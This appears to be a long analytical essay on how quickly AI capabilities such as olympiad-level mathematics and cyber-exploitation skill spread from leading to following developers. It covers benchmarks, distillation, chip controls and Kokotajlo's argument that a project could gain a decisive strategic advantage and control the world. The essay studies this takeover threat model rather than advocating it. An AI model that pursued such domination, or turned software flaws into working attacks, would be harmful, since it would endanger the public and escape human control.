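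The grading is uncertain too. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) lists an earlier human-graded score of 21.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on that exam. Yu and colleagues' automatic grader had given the same model 22.7, and Zhao and colleagues' medallists gave it 24.1. Huang objects that the automatic grader awards full marks for any correct final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. The same objection applies to P1, an open-weight physics model that scored 21.2 alone and 23.2 with a scaffold. P1 can't process figures, but a sister model that can did slightly worse.

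Figures account for much of the difference between the sciences and mathematics. For the 2026 exams, Zhao and colleagues gave text-only models written descriptions of the figures, drafted by Gemini 3.1 Pro and corrected by people. In a separate test on 12 questions, models scored 72.8% with the images, 71.7% with descriptions and 49.9% with neither. In chemistry, they scored five points higher with images than with descriptions. Models earned 78.4% of the marks in physical chemistry but 34.7% in stereochemistry, where the answer depends on how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space.

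A gold medal can also hide large differences between models in astronomy. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experts' grades for five closed models on astronomy olympiad exams. All five reached gold level on the 2025 theory exam, where the cutoff was only 31.3% of the marks and their scores ranged from 60.2% to 86.8%. On the data-analysis exam, which included plots and real measurements, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed at gold, Claude Opus 4.1 dropped to bronze and Claude Sonnet 4 won no medal.

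### Longer tasks, wider gaps

CAISI tests the same models on mathematics contests and software work, so their results on the two can be compared. The three contests require short answers, not proofs. In PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks.

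| Model | Three mathematics contests | PortBench | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 95.0–99.5% | 80.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 96.4–100% | 78.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95.7–97.3% | 60.7% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 95.7–97.1% | 43.8% | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 95.5–98.6% | 41.7% | 21.4% |

These five models did similarly well in mathematics, but on PortBench the open models passed little more than half as many tests as the leaders. The closed models also differed from each other. Opus 4.8 was almost 20 points behind Mythos Preview, from the same company.

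Results on harder mathematics would not have predicted the PortBench scores either. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the 2026 IMO in Cline's test, but the difference between their PortBench scores is within the margin of error.

Kimi K3 allows the most direct comparison between models with similar IMO scores, because Das reported full marks for it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Forkast (2026), a trade publication, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in that assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the American frontier models. Forkast does not list the models in that average. The average is higher than any score in CAISI's earlier test, so it presumably covers newer models, but they may not be the pair that Das tested.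 The Council on Foreign Relations speaker put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Kimi K3 kept up on other kinds of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and Sol in front-end coding (the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluation company Arena. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it was ahead of Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and DeepSeek's case shows how much that choice can matter.

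The length of a task may explain part of the pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out an attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on the ranges. Because both tests used the same model in the same field, they are better evidence of the effect of task length than a comparison between mathematics and programming. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap had narrowed.

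More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Open models were about seven months behind on a spatial reasoning test from September, which uses questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

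A model that is seven months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

The lag is longer on mathematics problems harder than an olympiad's. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, many of them at or near research level. Aigazine reports that Chinese open-weight models are about seven months behind on the first three tiers, with a wider gap on the harder tiers. Contests that every leading model has nearly mastered are too easy to measure this gap.

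Since then the leaders have moved on to famous open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

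Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The first solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

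If these results are of similar difficulty, Anthropic and OpenAI were at about the same level, and the lag between their announcements was four days. That assumption is very uncertain, because results on the Riemann hypothesis and linear programming cannot be compared on a common scale, as marks on the same exam can. The timing of each announcement also depended on when the company's own project happened to succeed.

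None of the three results came from a Chinese developer or an open-weight model, and there appears to be no report of either matching them by early December. Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Epoch AI's data include a Google DeepMind research system, AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, but list it as unreleased.

To catch up in research mathematics, a follower has to solve a different open problem from the leader, and mathematicians have to judge whether it was as hard. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, so a later model could have learned it from its training data, and a second proof would be little evidence of the model's ability. Any measurement of the open-weight lag in research mathematics will therefore be much less precise than the 131-day figure, even after somebody closes the gap.

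Two weeks is also a short time to wait for another developer to report a comparable result. But within 12 days of OpenAI's olympiad announcement, Google, ByteDance, Harmonic, and Huang and Yang had each reported five solved problems. The lack of a comparable report since the Riemann proof therefore slightly suggests that this skill is spreading more slowly between developers than olympiad skill did. It is not yet evidence about open-weight models, which would match the olympiad's pace if one produced a comparable result by 31 March 2027.

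## Arguments about how long a lead can last

The olympiad record suggests a simple argument about AI in general:

1. Gold-level mathematics spread from one developer to many within months.
2. Whatever caused this is at work in other skills too.
3. So once an AI system nears the top of the human range in a skill, its developer won't stay ahead for long.

The first premise is true if "spread" only means that more developers gained the skill. Several developers reached gold level within days of the first, and a downloadable model reached it after 131 days, but those dates don't show that anything passed from OpenAI to the others. Whether the second premise is true depends on what caused the spread. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous, because a follower can be a few months behind in time but far behind in ability.

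The argument also generalizes from olympiad mathematics, which is an atypical skill in some ways. The problems are public, a solution fits on a few pages and an expert can tell whether it is right. Open-weight models took longer to catch up in chemistry and biology, and CAISI found that models that were equally good at mathematics differed widely on long programming tasks.

### Six ways to catch up

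| Cause | Where it helped in olympiad mathematics | How well it carries over to other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Similar base models | Nearly every gold-level system | Well, while several companies can afford to train them |
| Knowing that the goal is reachable | Projects that developers started or expanded after July 2025 | Well, for any result that a developer announces |
| Published methods | Formal provers; systems built on DeepSeek's training recipe | Less well where leaders keep their methods secret |
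| Distillation | The small models of 2026 | Only where followers can get a stronger model's outputs |
| Test-time compute for sale | Huang and Yang's loop | Only where a model can recognise a good answer |
| Staff moves | ByteDance and Axiom, to an unknown extent | Well, but people take time to move |

Similar base models were probably the main reason the ability spread. Nvidia's system got most of its score from its general model, and search alone could improve the Qwen model behind Nomos 1 only a little. The same effect applies beyond mathematics, because rival companies train similar models on similar text at about the same time, and a better general model tends to be better at many things. This effect would weaken if training became so expensive that only one or two companies could afford it.

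A developer that announces a result also reveals that it is possible, which can persuade rivals to fund work they would otherwise have turned down. The size of this effect is hard to measure. Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and earn $30 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a one in five chance expects it to earn $6 million and turns it down. After a rival announces success, the same manager might put the chance at four in five and expect $24 million. DeepSeek's researchers cited Google's gold score as evidence that their approach could work.

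Leading developers have for years been restricting the third channel, published methods. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that, apart from leaks and independent rediscovery, advances in algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies. In olympiad mathematics, the leading developers' secrecy had less effect than this would suggest. Other developers needed only one good method, and although OpenAI and Google said little about theirs, DeepSeek and later Nvidia published theirs in detail.

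Distillation explains much of the later progress, when small models learned from DeepSeek's proofs. It can't explain the first wave of gold scores, because outsiders had no access to the models that OpenAI and Google had used. Renting test-time compute worked within days for Huang and Yang, but their loop relied on a model that could usually tell a sound proof from a flawed one. A model asked for a business plan gets no comparable signal, so more attempts may not produce a better plan. The evidence for staff moves is the weakest of the six. Some people are credited on more than one prover, but nobody has shown what they brought with them.

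The second premise is therefore roughly right for skills whose results are easy to check. For other skills, two of the six causes are weaker, so developers have less reason to expect those skills to spread as quickly as olympiad-level mathematics did.

### Who would have got there anyway?

Google, ByteDance and Harmonic would have reported the same results even if OpenAI had said nothing in July 2025. Google and ByteDance had already entered the contest with their own systems, and Harmonic published its proofs only nine days after OpenAI's announcement. These were parallel discoveries from a shared starting point. The results of SU-01 and QED-Nano are examples of diffusion, in which a model, data or a method passes from one developer to the next. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, their developers would have had no DeepSeek model to learn from. DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between the two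 categories. Its developers had time to react to the July announcements, but they trained their own judge of proofs and had no access to the winning models.

A developer may try to protect its lead by keeping a model and its methods private. This can slow diffusion, but it does not stop a rival that has already done most of the work needed to catch up.

Unreported failures make both processes look faster than they are. Suppose twelve rivals are working on a newly announced skill, each equally likely to succeed at any moment, with an average wait of twelve months. The fastest will succeed after about one month on average. After six months, about five will have reported success, with an average delay of less than three months, and the other seven will have published nothing. Averaging the published delays would therefore suggest that catching up takes less than three months, when the true average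 is twelve.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A government that wants to know when a second developer will have a dangerous skill should look at the fastest rival, so one month is the right answer. A company worried about one particular competitor should use twelve months.

Ant Group and Shanghai AI Laboratory both published olympiad results below gold level, but nobody knows how many other developers tried the 2025 problems and did not publish their results. The published record is therefore poor evidence of how long a typical follower takes to catch up, though it is good evidence of how soon the fastest do.

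### When the test runs out of marks

The argument is most likely to mislead when many systems have perfect or nearly perfect scores, as they did by July 2026. If the olympiad paper continued past 42 points with harder and harder problems and no maximum score, a leader and a follower could both improve by 3 points a month, with the follower always four months behind.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's score (of 42) | Follower's score (of 42) | Measured gap | Real gap |
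|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 48 | 36 | 42 | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 54 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 66 | 54 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 12 |

The leader reaches the maximum score of 42 in month 2 and the follower reaches it in month 6. From then on their scores are tied, although the follower hasn't gained on the leader. The dates when each first reached 42 still give the correct lag of four months, but the scores would look the same if the follower stopped improving in month 6.

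A recent change to a widely used index may show this effect on a larger scale. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 points and has fallen from fourth on the old version to twelfth. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as developers tuning their models to the old public tests or newer American models entering the ranking in the meantime.

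Some tasks limit how well any program can do, and a lead on them disappears as other developers approach that limit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. That left almost no room for improvement, so smaller developers could catch up. A teacher who only wants correct solutions to olympiad problems may likewise choose between the top models on price, but research mathematics has no such limit in sight.

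The third step of the argument therefore conflates leads on a test with leads in a skill. Leads on a test become short near its maximum score almost by definition, but the same is true of a skill only if further ability is of no use, which is rarely the case at the top of the human range.

### A fixed lag can be a growing gap

The size of a four-month lead in points depends on how fast the developers are improving. In the table, a four-month lead at 3 points a month is a gap of 12 points. If both developers speed up to 6 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 24 points.

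Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compares this to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. If each speeds up by 3 metres per second every second and the second car starts three seconds late, the leader is 13.5 metres ahead when the second car sets off. Seven seconds later it is 76.5 metres ahead, but the second car still passes every point on the ramp three seconds after the first.

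Chinese models can be "still only a few months behind" while the absolute gap in ability widens and the ratio stays the same. If ability doubles every year, a leader with a four-month lead is always about 26% ahead, however large the absolute difference becomes. If the doubling time shrinks to four months, the same lead gives the leader twice the follower's ability.

A lag in time can also change. In the second part of Kokotajlo's analogy, from *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a strong wind pushes both cars. The wind represents public progress, which everybody can use, and each car's engine represents the progress a developer makes in-house and keeps secret. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance between the cars grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

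In an invented example, a leader has 120 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 40 a month, so the lead is three months. Public research then speeds up, and the rival gains 400 a month. Even if the leader has 180 secret ideas by then, its lead is only about two weeks. It would need 1,200 to stay three months ahead.

Whether faster progress helps leaders or followers depends largely on how much of it the leader keeps to itself. In olympiad mathematics, much of it was public. Qi suspects that this is changing in AI generally, because the leading American companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones (recursive self-improvement). Rivals can't buy or download the process that produces this kind of progress.

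### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why a skill can spread widely without its pioneer losing the lead. In their model, the performance of an AI system depends on how much its developer invests in computation for training. Better chips and better algorithms raise the performance that each dollar buys, and this has two consequences at once:

- The *access effect*: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it.
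- The *performance effect*: a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move ahead.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had described the same two effects for methods that let a system learn from less data.

The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

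If a skill costs $1 billion to reach today, then at that rate a developer with $100 million can afford it after about 22 months, and one with $10 million after a little over three and a half years. But by the time the $100 million developer reaches it, the $1 billion developer can buy ten times as much effective training as the skill needs. The same fall in cost causes both effects, so the follower reaching the skill doesn't show that the leader has slowed down.

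The largest developers also raise their budgets, which widens the gap further. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4.

By these figures, gold-level mathematics spread too fast for cheaper training to be the main reason. Costs would have fallen by only about 37% in the 131 days before DeepSeek's release, so a developer would have needed nearly two thirds of the pioneer's budget to follow that quickly. Algorithms for language models may have improved faster than those for images, and the figures exclude test-time compute. But it seems more likely that the step from a good general model to olympiad gold was never very expensive, which would fit with OpenAI's project having started with three people. Skills that need a new generation of general models should follow the 22-month pattern more closely, unless someone gives such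 a model away.

Pilz and colleagues add that even a small lead can be very valuable in winner-take-all markets. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, but a slightly better mathematics tutor can't.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The most ambitious claim about leads is that one developer could use one to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the original picture, associated with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project's AI improves itself so rapidly that nobody else has time to respond.

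The usual objection is that technology rarely lets one project jump so far ahead. On this view, many companies and countries will improve together, trade with and steal from each other, and weaker parties can form a coalition against the leader, so no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts the gradual picture but not the conclusion. He starts from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then argues in four steps:

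- During the industrial era, a lead of 30 years would have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example.
- If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks from 30 years to between 3 years and 0.3 years.
- Spying and leaks won't speed up as much, because people and institutions will still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
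- Investors will fund a leading project for years without a profit, so it can keep its discoveries secret.

A project that keeps its own discoveries secret can still use all the public ones, so it can have more discoveries to work with than any rival even if it makes only a small share of the total. Kokotajlo put the chance of some project gaining a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more.

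The lower end of his range, 0.3 years, is about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days that gold-level mathematics took to reach an open-weight model. Taken at face value, this would make the olympiad lag long enough to be decisive, but only if the world were changing 100 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had assumed that a project with a growing stock of secret ideas would also keep its lead, measured in years, and he used the analogy of cars in the wind to explain why this is wrong. He wrote that if a leader makes only a tenth of the progress it relies on, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a corporation responsible for 30% of the important research could probably gain a decisive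 advantage.

The correction doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear which kind of lead would decide a conflict. One reader of the *Review* asked whether the power to dominate should depend on how many ideas a project is ahead, regardless of how much time that represents. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that this would make a better model. If so, a project could lose most of its lead in time and still become more dangerous. Another reader suggested that an overwhelming lead in one important capability differs from a moderate lead in all of them, but gold-level mathematics gave OpenAI neither.

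Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one by using advanced AI for lobbying and activism.

The historical comparison behind the original argument is also weaker than it looks, because an army from 1939 would have struggled in 1910 without the fuel, spare parts and trading partners it depended on. A technological lead is similarly worth less to a developer that still depends on others for chips and electricity.

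A lead can matter a great deal without being decisive in this sense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader can use the months before a dangerous skill spreads to build defences, for example by finding and repairing software weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them. Whether four months is enough depends on how quickly people install the repairs. A lead helps less in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

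### The case for longer leads

Developers can keep their best models to themselves. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, in April 2026 Anthropic gave only 40 organisations in the United States and Britain access to Claude Mythos, which could find weaknesses in widely used software. Withholding a model directly lengthens the access lag. It also blocks distillation, since rivals can't train on answers they never see, and the developer can still use the model for research.

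American officials are trying to cut China off from advanced chips more completely. The United States already barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing export limits.

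Many restricted chips probably reached China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of buying servers with restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The headline presents this allegation as fact. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

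Fewer chips could also mean less frequent releases, which would lengthen a company's average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. If each model arrives three months behind a steadily improving leader and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If releases are a year apart, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine.

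Distillation is the other target. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. China's commerce ministry says the American government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The public evidence comes mainly from the accusers, and none of it shows how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

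The share of Chinese progress that depends on American help could make a large difference to how long a lead would last. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety. Chinese models that were 12 points behind and gained 3 points a month would close the gap in four months if the leaders stood still. If 2 of those 3 points depended on American help and the leaders also cut off that help, closing the gap would take twelve months. The usual estimates of the lag don't distinguish between these two cases.

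Chinese export controls could also make open-weight models scarcer. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese officials are considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the country's most advanced models. Foreign customers could still use them online. A download ban would lengthen the open-weight lag for the rest of the world without making any Chinese developer less capable.

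### The case for continued fast spread

These restrictions apply mostly to Chinese companies, but the developers closest behind an American leader are usually American, so chip controls don't slow OpenAI when Anthropic is ahead. Withholding a model also doesn't stop a rival from releasing its own. While Anthropic was limiting Mythos to 40 organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers and claimed that it had many of the same capabilities. CAISI's tests partly support this claim. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on long programming tasks but was well behind it at turning software flaws into attacks.

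China also has many potential followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. With so many developers, it matters less if any one of them has a bad year. If one company released a model only once a year, an equally strong company that released its own halfway between those releases would bring the average lag back from nine months to six. This reply is weakened by the new chip rule, which affects all the Chinese developers at the same time.

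Distillation is hard to police. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects attempts to stop it to fail. One reason may be that distillation can look like ordinary use. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. American companies also benefit from openness. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so both sides would lose something in a complete separation.

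It is too early to see what the November rule will do. Models on the market in early December finished most of their training before it took effect, so the rule can't explain the gap that Qi describes. If the rule works, the first sign should be a longer wait for the next Chinese models in 2027.

Even a rule that works perfectly would mainly affect skills that no open model has yet, and open models can already do olympiad mathematics. Other people have already downloaded Nvidia's training examples and the weights of DeepSeek's provers, and SU-01's developers needed only about a hundred chips to turn material of this kind into a gold-level system.
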